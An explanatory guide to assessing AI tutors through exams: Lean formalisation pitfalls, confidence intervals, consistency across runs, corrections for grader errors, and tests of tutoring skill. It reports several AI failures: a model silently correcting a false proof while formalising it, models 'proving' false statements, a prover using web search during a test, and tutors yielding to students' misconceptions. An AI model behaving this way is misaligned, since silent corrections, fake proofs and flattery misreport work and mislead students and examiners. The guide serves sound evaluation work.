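Lean accepts a valid proof whether a model worked it out or copied it. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, scored 86%, but its interface has no setting to turn off web search. Vals AI found that Aristotle had searched the web on 60 of the 100 problems. It solved all of the other 40, so it solved 46 of the 60. It is unknown how many of those 46 it could have solved offline. The language models had no internet access, and Vals AI turned off web search for AlephProver.

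AlephProver scored 100% only on its second run. On the first, which allowed $75 and 90 minutes per problem, it scored 99%. Logical Intelligence then said it had intended a larger budget, and Vals AI reran the whole test with $500 and 24 hours per problem. The proof missing from the first run cost $113. AlephProver had also failed that problem in three retries with the original budget, so it probably needed the extra money. But the other systems, including the four language models that scored 99%, each had one run.

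Vals AI also changed its grader to accept proofs that use `native_decide`, a command that proves a claim by running compiled code. An earlier version rejected these proofs, which depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Vals AI made the change because its instructions to models had never forbidden the command. This changed seven models' results by one problem each, equal to the gap between first and fifth place. Other benchmarks still forbid the command, so the same proof can be accepted on one benchmark and rejected on another.

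DeepSeek V4 had the lowest score, 16%, even though it proved nearly everything it submitted. It usually ran out of turns without submitting anything, despite repeated warnings and a last turn in which it could only submit. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how well it can prove theorems.

### One missing condition

A formal statement can be wrong in ways that Lean won't flag. Take the proof question from the first section, "prove that the queue settles into a steady state if and only if λ < μ". A steady state is a list of probabilities *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂, …, where *p*ₙ is the chance that *n* customers are present. The list has to meet these conditions:

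- no *p*ₙ is negative
- λ*p*ₙ = μ*p*ₙ₊₁ for every *n*, so the queue grows from *n* to *n* + 1 customers as often as it shrinks back
- the probabilities add up to 1

If the translator omits the last condition, setting every *p*ₙ to zero satisfies the other two, whatever the rates. The claim "if λ < μ, a steady state exists" then has a one-line proof, and a model can get credit for it without using any queueing theory. The claim "if a steady state exists, then λ < μ" becomes false, so even a model that can give the correct argument will fail. Lean accepts both faulty statements as valid code.

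Conditions that a textbook leaves unstated cause similar trouble. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation of the claim that a nonempty set of real *n* × *n* matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook implicitly assumes that the matrices have inverses, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix then meets every assumption but doesn't contain the identity, so the formal statement is false. One of three human reviewers and one of two model judges still gave this translation 10 out of 10.

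### How often translations are wrong

Zhang and colleagues had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 198 of them, meaning that Lean accepted the code as well-formed. Two model judges accepted 131 of these translations, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the other 67 were wrong.

Much of the problem came from using Lean's error messages as a guide. When GPT-5.2 could see them, the share of its translations that compiled rose from 24% to 89%. But the number that compiled but were rejected by the judges also rose, from 9 to 76, because a model can remove an error by changing the theorem's meaning.

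Zhang and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which did much better. AI reviewers examined the translations that a model judge rejected, but nobody reviewed the ones it accepted. When an expert checked 70 accepted translations from the older agent, 3 were wrong, so the newer models' true error rates may be a few percentage points higher than the table shows.

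Expert-reviewed statements can also be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of more than 7,500 statements, mostly from research mathematics. An audit of a fixed set of 100 found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Four of these were impossible to prove, three were weaker than the original claim, and the other seven changed the meaning only slightly.

| Statements | Translator | Errors found |
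|---|---|---|
| University textbooks | GPT-5.2 agent | 54 of 198 that compiled (27%) |
| University textbooks | GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 214 that compiled (0.5%) |
| University textbooks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 218 that compiled (1.4%) |
| *Formal Conjectures* | Contributors, with expert review | 14 of 100 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because research problems are harder to state than textbook theorems. Simpler problems have errors too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable statements in a widely used set of 488 problems, many from school competitions.

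Even with an error rate of 2%, there is a one in three chance that at least one of 20 exam questions has a wrong formal statement. An examiner therefore has to check each one, and several tests can help:

- Translate it back. In the method described in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a model that can't see the comments turns the code into plain English, which a judge compares with the original.
- Try numbers. With λ = 3 and μ = 2, no steady state should exist, but the faulty statement allows one.
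- Look for contradictory assumptions. If the assumptions can never all be true, any conclusion follows from them.
- Try to prove the opposite. *Formal Conjectures* regularly has automated provers attempt both proofs and disproofs, and most of their successes turn out to reveal faulty statements.

A single language-model judge is not enough to check whether a statement has been translated correctly into formal language. In tests reported in *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), language-model judges caught only 63.3% of mistranslated statements. A method that checks which consequences follow from the formal statement caught 89.6% and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the correct ones.

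### Checking a tutor's written proof

Students read proofs in ordinary language, so a Lean score alone is weak evidence of the quality of the proofs a tutor will show them. An examiner can ask the model for a written proof first and then for a formal version, but the written proof may be wrong even if Lean accepts the formal one.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of a model correcting a false proof while translating it into Lean. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A grader that treated this as a check of the written proof would have wrongly accepted it.

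In advanced work, a Lean proof can also establish less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time comes with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. The Lean proof doesn't confirm the paper's estimate, though they don't claim that the estimate is wrong, and the main theorem is still proved.

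Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. That result concerns the worst case, and a one-page exam answer is usually much clearer. A more practical worry is that models tend to correct mistakes without flagging them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed single numbers, symbols or steps in proofs of mostly school-level problems, then had seven models translate them. The models often restored the original content instead of translating the altered proof. Most of these models were small and specialised, but the GPT-6 Astra example shows that strong models can do this too.

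Somebody has to compare the written proof with its Lean version. This is easier if the model writes each step of the written proof as a separate `have` line in Lean. The examiner can then check that each line makes the same claim as the matching sentence, without checking the logic that connects the steps. The examiner can also test whether the model translates mistakes faithfully by giving it a few written proofs with planted errors. If Lean rejects a formal version, an expert should read the written proof before anyone marks it wrong.

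Tutors that check students' proofs also need a way to catch misreadings. In *LeanSide* (2026), Guo, Kothari and colleagues built a system that translates a student's proof into Lean and shows its interpretation of each step in plain language, so the student can see whether it has misread a step. It marks verified steps in green and unverified ones in yellow. It can also warn about a large jump, since a proof that Lean accepts may skip a step that the course requires.

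Checking proofs this way depends heavily on accurate translation into Lean. An earlier system, *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o mini to translate correct proofs in basic arithmetic and got at most 26.7% of them entirely right. An error message from Lean could therefore mean that either the student or the translator had made a mistake. Current models are much stronger, but the ambiguity remains. Most instructors also lack the expertise to use formal tools, as *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) points out.

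### Physics and modelling questions

Lean works best in subjects that Mathlib already covers well, such as algebra, analysis and number theory. Ravi and colleagues chose only problems that could be stated and proved using Mathlib, so even a perfect score on such a test is weak evidence of ability in topics that the library lacks.

Many physics derivations are harder to formalise because they rely on approximations and unstated assumptions. *AxQM* (Yin, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a school exercise that asks students to show that a particle starting from rest with constant acceleration *a* travels a distance proportional to the square of the time. A careless translation defines the distance as *at*²/2 and then proves that it equals *at*²/2. Lean accepts this proof, although it skips the derivation. A faithful translation assumes that the position has second derivative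 *a* and that the initial position and speed are zero, then derives the formula.

They found a similar fault in an existing benchmark for quantum algorithms. One task was to show that an error *f*(*m*) is at most *K*/*m* for some fixed number *K*. The formal statement let *K* depend on *m*, so setting *K* = *m* × *f*(*m*) proves it trivially.

Physicists are nevertheless extending the method to their field. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 college-level physics statements, of which Claude Sonnet 4 proved 35%. AxQM, released in September 2026, has 1,019 tasks from a standard quantum computing textbook. It covers only systems with finitely many dimensions, which suits quantum bits but leaves out much of a graduate quantum mechanics course, including the hydrogen atom. Formalizing physics can also reveal mistakes that physicists have missed. *Formalizing the stability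 of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) reports an error in the published literature on this particle physics model.

Lean can't check whether a model fits the situation in a question. For example, it can confirm the formula for the average wait if arrivals are random and service times are exponential, but not that these assumptions suit a help desk where most customers arrive at lunchtime. If a question asks for both a model and a derivation, an examiner can mark the choice of assumptions by hand and use Lean only for the derivation.

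## Turning marks into a score with its uncertainty

A model that gets 17 of 20 closed questions right scores 85%, but 20 other questions on the same syllabus could easily have given 75% or 95%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that the examiner could have used. The model's true accuracy is the score it would get on the whole pool, and a confidence interval is a range of plausible values for that accuracy.

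### The range around 17 out of 20

The textbook method starts with the standard error, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the score and *n* the number of questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 17 out of 20, the standard error is 8 percentage points and the interval runs from 69% to 101%, although a score can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never makes a mistake.

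The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It takes each possible true accuracy θ in turn and keeps it if the observed score lies within 1.96 of the standard errors that θ itself implies:

|0.85 − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/20)

At θ = 64%, the standard error is 10.7 points, and 1.96 times that is 21 points, which is just enough to reach 85%. At the other end, the limit is close to 95%. Solving for θ with *k* correct answers out of *n* gives the two ends directly:

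(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

For 17 out of 20, this is (18.92 ± 3.67)/23.84, or 64% to 95%. It takes four times as many questions to make the interval about half as wide:

| Correct answers | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 68 of 80 | 85% | 76% to 91% |
| 272 of 320 | 85% | 81% to 88% |

A perfect score also leaves a lot of room for error. A model with error rate *e* gets all 20 questions right with probability (1 − *e*)²⁰, which falls to 5% at *e* = 14%. So a tutor that makes a mistake on one question in seven could still pass a 20-question exam without losing a mark. (The Wilson interval goes up to 16%, because it allows 2.5% for bad luck in each direction instead of 5% in one.)

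Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated tests with known true accuracies. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula when there are many questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one worked well even on very short tests. Miller recommends the textbook formula for tests with many questions, so that advice conflicts with theirs less than their title suggests. Most course exams have 40 questions or fewer, and for those the Wilson interval is the better choice.

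### Parts that build on each other

If the 20 marks come from five problems with four parts each, they contain less information than marks from 20 separate questions. A model that gets part (a) wrong may lose the marks for (b), (c) and (d) because of the same mistake.

When every problem has *m* parts, a correlation of ρ between parts of the same problem multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With four parts and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the 20 parts count as eight independent questions. The interval around 85% widens to about 50% to 97%. If one mistake always made every part of a problem wrong, the 20 parts would count as only five.

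Adjusting for related questions matters in large tests too. Miller calculated the standard error with and without the adjustment, using results from Anthropic models. The adjusted figure was three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and almost twice as large on MGSM, which contains the same school mathematics problems in several languages. The same issue arises with the Iranian doctoral exam, because Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad collected 866 answers from each model to only 433 questions.

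Five problems are too few to estimate ρ well. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's adjustment still gives unreliable intervals on small tests. Their Bayesian method did well, but they tested it on data simulated from the model it assumes, which gave it an advantage. A cautious examiner can report both the number of whole problems and the number of parts, and use the number of problems as *n*.

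### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 17 of the 20 questions right and model B gets 14. Only the questions that exactly one model got right help to decide which is better. Say A alone solved four and B alone solved one. If the models were equally good, each of these five questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen 37.5% of the time, so the exam gives almost no reason to prefer A.

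Even if B solved no question that A missed, A would have to solve at least six that B missed to get that chance below 5%. On a 20-question exam, that is a gap of 30 percentage points.

Pairing the answers in this way helps more on longer tests. Suppose A gets 170 of 200 questions right and B gets 160. With only the two totals, an examiner would report a gap of 5 points with a margin of 7.4 either way. If the examiner also knows that A alone solved 15 questions and B alone solved 5, the margin shrinks to 4.3 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that, in favourable cases, pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than the totals alone can. Publishing the mark for every question is therefore worthwhile, because others can then pair their own models' answers with those of the models tested.

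Many questions don't help compare models because all the models get them right or all get them wrong. In the Iranian exam, 48.3% of the questions were answered correctly by all four models in both languages, and another 6.5% by none of them in either language. Any ranking of the models depends on the remaining 45%.

Miller estimates that it takes about 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap between two models 80% of the time, even if their answers never vary between runs. This looks slightly too high, because the calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, while the stated assumptions (scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models) give 1/12, or about 727 questions. Both totals are far more than any course exam has. With 40 questions of evenly spread difficulty and one run per model, the true gap would have to be about 29 points for the same 80%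 chance of detection. Ten runs per model would reduce that to about 15 points.

### Right on average or right every time

A score of 90% can describe two very different tutors. One has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly. The other always gets the same 90% of questions right and always fails the rest. Over five runs, they look like this:

| | 90% chance on every question | Always right on 90% of questions |
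|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Questions right in all five runs | 59% | 90% |
| Questions right in at least one run | over 99.9% | 90% |

The 59% is 0.9⁵. Papers often call the second row pass^5 and the third pass@5. The names are easy to confuse, and reporting only pass@5 makes an erratic model look excellent.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) put current models through a set of financial auditing tasks eight times each (September 2026):

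| Model | Passed on one run | Passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same score on a single run, but Kimi K3 passed almost no tasks reliably. Opus 5.5 passed 44% of the tasks on every run, 43% on only some runs, and 13% on none.

Consistency also depends on the test, so an examiner can't assume that a model will be as steady on a new exam as it was on another. *CausalDS* (2026) gave three models ten attempts at a 45-task data science exam, and GPT-6 Astra's success hardly varied between attempts.

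Stronger models may differ from weaker ones mainly in consistency. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on cases that required finding the cause of a fault. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. One system using Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs, so a single run could have put it ahead of or behind a rival by luck.

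A model can also be consistently wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam in five waves. The average score on the unmodified problems was 58.7%, and the best model scored 83.4%. The study's consistency index measures how often the final answer changed, so a model that repeats the same mistake five times gets a perfect consistency score. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical test, reports separately how often a model gave the right verdict every time and how often it gave the same wrong one every time. The second figure matters for a tutor because a student who asks again to check an answer will get the same wrong answer.

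Students will not all use the examiner's wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing the questions changed the overall accuracy of 13 models only modestly, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates of more than 23% in the worst cases.

### How many runs to do

Repeating an exam reduces the uncertainty from the model's own variation, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Miller calculates that if difficulty is evenly spread, averaging two runs cuts the variance by a third, averaging four cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Four or five runs are enough for most purposes.

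The examiner should average the runs for each question, then calculate the uncertainty across questions. Five runs of a 20-question exam produce 100 marks, but the sample size is still 20.

*ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (2026) reports 50 sessions on each of three quantum programming assignments, and ChatGPT passed all 150. For any one of the three, a failure rate above about 6% is unlikely. But the sample for judging other assignments of the same kind is only three, and three passes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

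Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to stop the answers from varying, because this can change the score. For example, if a model's chances of answering the questions on a true/false test correctly are spread evenly between one third and 100%, it will average 67%. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier answer, and its score rises to 75%. If students will use the tutor at its normal settings, the examiner should test it at those settings.

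### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

All of these intervals assume that the marks are right. On a public part of PHYBench, the physics test that gives partial credit for similar formulas, the original grader marked 26.5% of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers fully correct. With 100 questions, the Wilson interval is about 19% to 36%. After Ansari and colleagues corrected the marking and dropped 13 faulty questions, the score rose to 90.2%, far outside the interval, which accounts only for chance in the choice of questions and not for grading errors.

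If an examiner knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, a short formula can correct the score. Let *t* be the true share of correct answers, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. The grader passes a share 1 − *r* of the correct answers and a share *a* of the wrong ones, so the observed pass rate is

*o* = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a* = *a* + *t*(1 − *r* − *a*)

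and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*o* − *a*)/(1 − *r* − *a*)

The hypothetical grader in the first section had *a* = 30% and *r* = 5%, and it passed 82% of the answers. The formula gives (0.82 − 0.30)/0.65 = 80%, which is the true share of correct answers. Rogan and Gladen published this method for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to model graders.

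In *QEDBENCH*, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, with *a* = 39.6% and *r* = 12.3%. The corrected rate is (0.722 − 0.396)/0.481 = 67.8%, almost exactly the 67.7% that the experts passed. This agreement checks the arithmetic but doesn't test the method, because the error rates come from the same proofs and experts.

In every 100 proofs, DeepSeek-V3 passed about 13 flawed ones and failed about 8 valid ones. Most of these mistakes cancelled out, so the raw figure was only 4.5 points too high. This cancelling doesn't help a student who wants to know whether one particular proof is right.

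They would not cancel for a much weaker or stronger solver either. If DeepSeek-V3's error rates stayed the same, it would report these scores:

| True share of valid proofs | Share that the grader passes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 76% | 76% |
| 95% | 85% |
| 100% | 88% |

The raw score equals the true score *t* only when *t* = *a*/(*a* + *r*), which is 76% here. It is too high when *t* is below that value and too low when *t* is above it. Grading errors also shrink every difference between models by about half, because they multiply it by 1 − *r* − *a*, which is 0.481.

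### What GPT-5.5's 64.5% might mean

The trained grader in *AdvancedMathBench* has *a* = 15.0% and *r* = 20.6%, so a solver that made no errors would score only about 79%. Correcting for these rates raises GPT-5.5's undergraduate score from 64.5% to (0.645 − 0.150)/0.644, or about 77%, and its doctoral score from 48.9% to about 53%.

These corrected scores are rough because the error rates come from only 94 proofs. The rates are consistent with the grader rejecting 7 of 34 valid proofs and accepting 9 of 60 flawed ones. Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the score and the error rates. If those are the counts, it runs from about 60% to 100%.

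The 94 proofs are also unusual because the researchers chose ones that were hard to mark. One result in the same paper shows that the rates can't apply to every solver. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 2.2% on the doctoral problems, but a grader with *a* = 15% should pass about 15% of the proofs even if all of them are flawed. The formula therefore gives the model a score of −20%, which is impossible. The grader must have been much better at rejecting gpt-oss-120b's proofs than at rejecting the difficult ones in the sample.

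The grader's error rates may also differ for GPT-5.5. If the grader passed only 5% of GPT-5.5's flawed proofs, the corrected undergraduate score would be 80%. If *a* stayed at 15% but the grader failed only 10% of the valid proofs, the corrected score would be 66%. The error rates may also vary by subject, as they may have in QEDBench.

### When a correction makes things worse

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the share of correct answers changes, as long as the grader's two error rates stay the same. An examiner could then measure the rates once and reuse them for every new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when the rates change.

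One of his cases compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better, but a model grader's raw marks put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates nearly doubled that false deficit to 21.8 points, with a 95% interval from 12 to 34 points that excluded the true difference.

This happened because the grader was far worse at judging Gemma 3's answers. The quantity 1 − *r* − *a*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for Gemma 3. The formula divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any error in the rates. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 35 ahead. Fiedler advises evaluators to report this quantity for each model and to make weaker claims when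 it is low or differs between models.

The safest course is to measure the grader's errors on the answers of the very model being scored. That takes an audit sample.

### Running an audit sample

An audit sample is a random part of the machine-marked answers that experts mark again. Sampling is pointless for a single exam with 40 proofs, because an expert can mark all of them in about 30 hours at QEDBench's pace of about 45 minutes per proof. It becomes worthwhile with several hundred answers.

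Suppose a model has written proofs for a bank of 400 questions, and the grader has passed 300 and failed 100. The examiner can then proceed as follows:

1. Fix the grader's instructions before the audit, and draw a fresh sample if they change afterwards.
2. Draw a small pilot at random, say 10 passes and 10 fails, to get a rough idea of the error rates. Suppose it suggests that 10% of the passes are flawed and 20% of the fails are valid.
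3. Work out the sample size. For a margin of 5 points, the total is (1.96/0.05)² × (0.75 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.25 × √(0.20 × 0.80))², or about 163 proofs. The two terms in the last bracket are 0.225 and 0.100, and splitting the sample in that proportion gives 113 passes and 50 fails.
4. Draw those proofs at random from the two piles, counting the pilot towards the total. Hide the grader's verdicts and reasons from the experts, and have a second expert mark some of the proofs independently.
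5. Combine the results. If the experts confirm 90% of the passes and overturn 20% of the fails, the corrected score is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 72.5%, with a margin of about 5 points.

Scaled up to all 400 proofs, the audit implies 270 valid and 30 flawed passes, and 20 valid and 80 flawed fails. By this estimate, the grader passed 30 of the 110 flawed proofs, a false acceptance rate of 27%, and failed 20 of the 290 valid ones, a false rejection rate of 7%. The 10% of passes that were flawed should not be reported as the false acceptance rate, because it is a share of all passes rather than of all flawed proofs.

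Without the grader, the same margin would take about 306 expert marks, so the audit saves nearly half the work. Sampling from the two piles is more efficient than estimating *a* and *r* first and putting them into the correction formula. Lee and colleagues calculated when that formula beats having experts mark a random sample of the same size. If both error rates are equal, the grader has to be right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven model graders they tested on human preferences between chatbot replies was good enough.

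Lee and colleagues also give an example where about 200 expert marks produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The example is a poor guide for exams because its corrected accuracy is zero, and the formula cuts off the half of the interval below zero. With the same grader and a raw score of 70%, 200 marks split equally between correct and wrong answers would give a margin of about 8 points either way.

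The 5-point margin in the worked example covers only uncertainty from the audit and applies only to these 400 proofs. If the score is meant to describe the whole subject, the choice of questions adds more uncertainty. The calculation also treats the experts as always right. If two of them disagree on 10% of the proofs, a 5-point margin is too narrow.

To compare two models, the examiner needs an audit sample for each, ideally on the same questions. The published result for one model could read: "In one run in December 2026, the grader passed 300 of Model A's 400 proofs. The corrected score is 72.5%, plus or minus 5 points, based on 163 expert marks. The margin covers audit error only. The grader's false acceptance rate was 27% and its false rejection rate was 7%."

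## What an exam score says about a tutor

Suppose a model scores 95% on a new, carefully marked exam, and the department wants to tell students that they can rely on it as a tutor. That advice is sound only if several other things are true:

- the model knows the parts of the course that the exam didn't cover
- it can apply its knowledge to a student's own questions and mistakes
- its remaining errors are so rare, or so easy to notice, that they seldom mislead anyone
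- students who use it learn more than they would have without it

A score on an exam that samples the syllabus well is good evidence of how much the model knows. The other conditions need different tests, and models with similar exam scores can get very different results on those tests.

### The case for exams

Even a patient tutor will mislead students about a problem it can't solve. Nikolic, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) 24x7 Tutor*, tested four AI tutors from 2024 on engineering and mathematics. On the pressure drop in a water pipe, the tutors gave the correct answer in only 3 of 8 cases. Some used a valid equation in the wrong situation, and others used the wrong equation. A single exam question on pipe flow would probably have revealed this weakness.

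Solving a problem may also help a model judge other people's work on it, but the direct evidence is weak. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, asked GPT-5 to solve 400 competition problems. Separately, they showed it a worked solution to each problem and asked it to find the first wrong step, if any. GPT-5 judged 70.5% of the solutions correctly when it had solved the problem, and 24.6% when it had not.

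That gap could also arise because easy problems probably had more error-free solutions. GPT-5 correctly judged 87.4% of the error-free solutions but only 7.4% of the flawed ones. If 79% of the solutions to problems it solved were error-free, compared with 21.5% for problems it didn't solve, the whole gap would appear even if solving a problem didn't help it judge solutions at all. The 7.4% may also be too low because of how steps are numbered. The benchmark counts them from zero, and in one published example GPT-4 described the right error but gave a step number that was one too high.

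Asking models to prove false statements provides better evidence. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 2025 competition problems to make 501 plausible but false statements, then asked models to prove them. On proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 20.8% of the false versions of problems it could solve and 47.2% of the false versions of problems it could not. Nine of the eleven models compared this way had a clear gap in the same direction.

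A poor exam score is therefore a good reason to reject a tutor, but a tutor that scores well still needs to be tested on its teaching.

### Finding a mistake and giving a hint

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,490 tutoring conversations in six subjects, at high-school and Advanced Placement level. In each, the model must adapt an explanation to a confused student, assess a student's work or give a hint. Experts wrote a separate list of criteria for every conversation. Important criteria are worth 5 points and the others 1, but a reply loses 5 points for some bad behaviour, such as giving away the answer when the student asked for a hint. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decides which criteria each reply meets.

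Under these rules, a perfect exam answer can be a very poor reply. Suppose a student working on the help-desk derivation starts the sum of probabilities at *n* = 1 instead of *n* = 0, gets *p*₀ = 1/2 and asks for a hint. One tutor replies with the full correct solution. Another says that the first step is right and asks whether the sum allows for an empty desk. With invented criteria in the style of TutorBench, their scores would be:

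| Criterion | Points | Full solution | Question about the empty desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to where the sum starts | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Confirms that the earlier step is right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the student something to work out | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reveals that *p*₀ = 1/3 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Total, out of 7 | | 1 (14%) | 7 (100%) |

In October 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.65%. On average, models scored 47.16% for adapting explanations, 51.56% for assessing students' work and 54.07% for giving hints. Claude models gave better hints than the others but scored lower overall, so the best tutor depends on what a student needs.

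Srinivasa and colleagues kept only conversations on which at least three of five models had scored below 50%, so these scores don't mean that almost half of all AI tutoring is bad. Mistakes by the model grader may also have caused some of the lost points.

Newer models have improved surprisingly little. In November 2026, Muse Spark was well ahead on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *TutorBench*, with 68.55%. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 56.62%, only 1.3 points more than GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.99%, less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leaderboard doesn't include the leading models of late 2026, which may do much better.

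AI tutors also have difficulty giving hints at university level. In the calculus course described in *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, instructors judged that only 44.7% of the tutor's replies fully gave the kind of help the student had asked for. The tutor did worst on hints, checks of students' work and clarifications. Similarly, Nikolic and colleagues found that when a student had finished the first step of a long calculation, the tutors often wrote out all the remaining steps.

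*MathTutorBench* (2025), a test based on high-school mathematics, reports a trade-off between subject expertise and teaching skill, and worse results in longer conversations. Asking a model about teaching methods wouldn't show how well it teaches. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) used 923 dialogues based on case studies of students with learning and behavioural difficulties, and found that models were better at choosing a suitable strategy from a list than at writing a suitable reply. Even the best of 11 models met a criterion in 55.8% of the open-ended cases (October 2026).

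### Keeping to the course

An answer that derives the help-desk wait from Little's law deserves full marks in an exam, but it is a poor explanation for a student whose course hasn't covered the law.

The calculus tutor's developers fine-tuned a small model on the course's past questions and answers, so it used the instructor's notation and examples. In autumn 2025, it answered questions on the course forum, and the instructor reviewed every reply. He endorsed 26.3% unchanged, edited 1.4%, added a comment to 27.6% and deleted 44.7%. (Coincidentally, 44.7% of replies also fully matched the student's request.) Most of the deleted replies weren't factually wrong. More often, they were too complicated or misunderstood the student's question. Another instructor might have kept more of them, but a correctness score alone would have missed these problems.

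Some of these problems are easy to fix. When o4-mini reviewed model solutions from a first-year mathematics course, it criticised some steps that the course allowed. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* found that listing the allowed assumptions in the prompt largely prevented this. An examiner can give the tutor the students' course notes, then count how often it uses a result students haven't been taught or rejects one they are allowed to use.

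### Holding to a correct answer

In an exam, nobody argues with the model's answer. A student might well reply, "My notes say 60 minutes."

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, built a test of how AI tutors respond when a student defends a misconception. The test covers 360 misconceptions from six subjects. A simulated student defends each one in three ways: by using technical language from the wrong context, by appealing to an authority such as lecture notes, and by asking the tutor not to say the student is wrong. The student makes each defense at three levels of confidence, which gives 3,240 short dialogues.

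GPT-5.2 resisted misplaced technical language better than appeals to authority or feelings, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave in to the technical language. A single overall score would hide that difference. The results are preliminary because the study covers only two models and uses misconceptions generated by language models. It is also hard to tell whether a polite reply corrects a misconception or accepts it, so Kasneci and Kasneci report how often their two judges disagreed.

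Sometimes the tutor should defer to the notes. If the notes define the wait to include service time, 60 minutes is the right answer for the help desk, and a good tutor would ask how the notes define "wait". Kasneci and Kasneci accept this kind of deference and count a failure only when the tutor endorses or blurs a misconception it should have corrected. A fair test also needs cases in which the tutor is wrong and the student is right. Without them, a tutor that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

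### False premises and doubt

Exam questions nearly always have an answer, but students often ask for help proving something false. In *BrokenMath*, GPT-5 produced a "proof" for 28.5% of the false statements and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1%. Telling DeepSeek to check the statement before attempting a proof cut its rate by about half.

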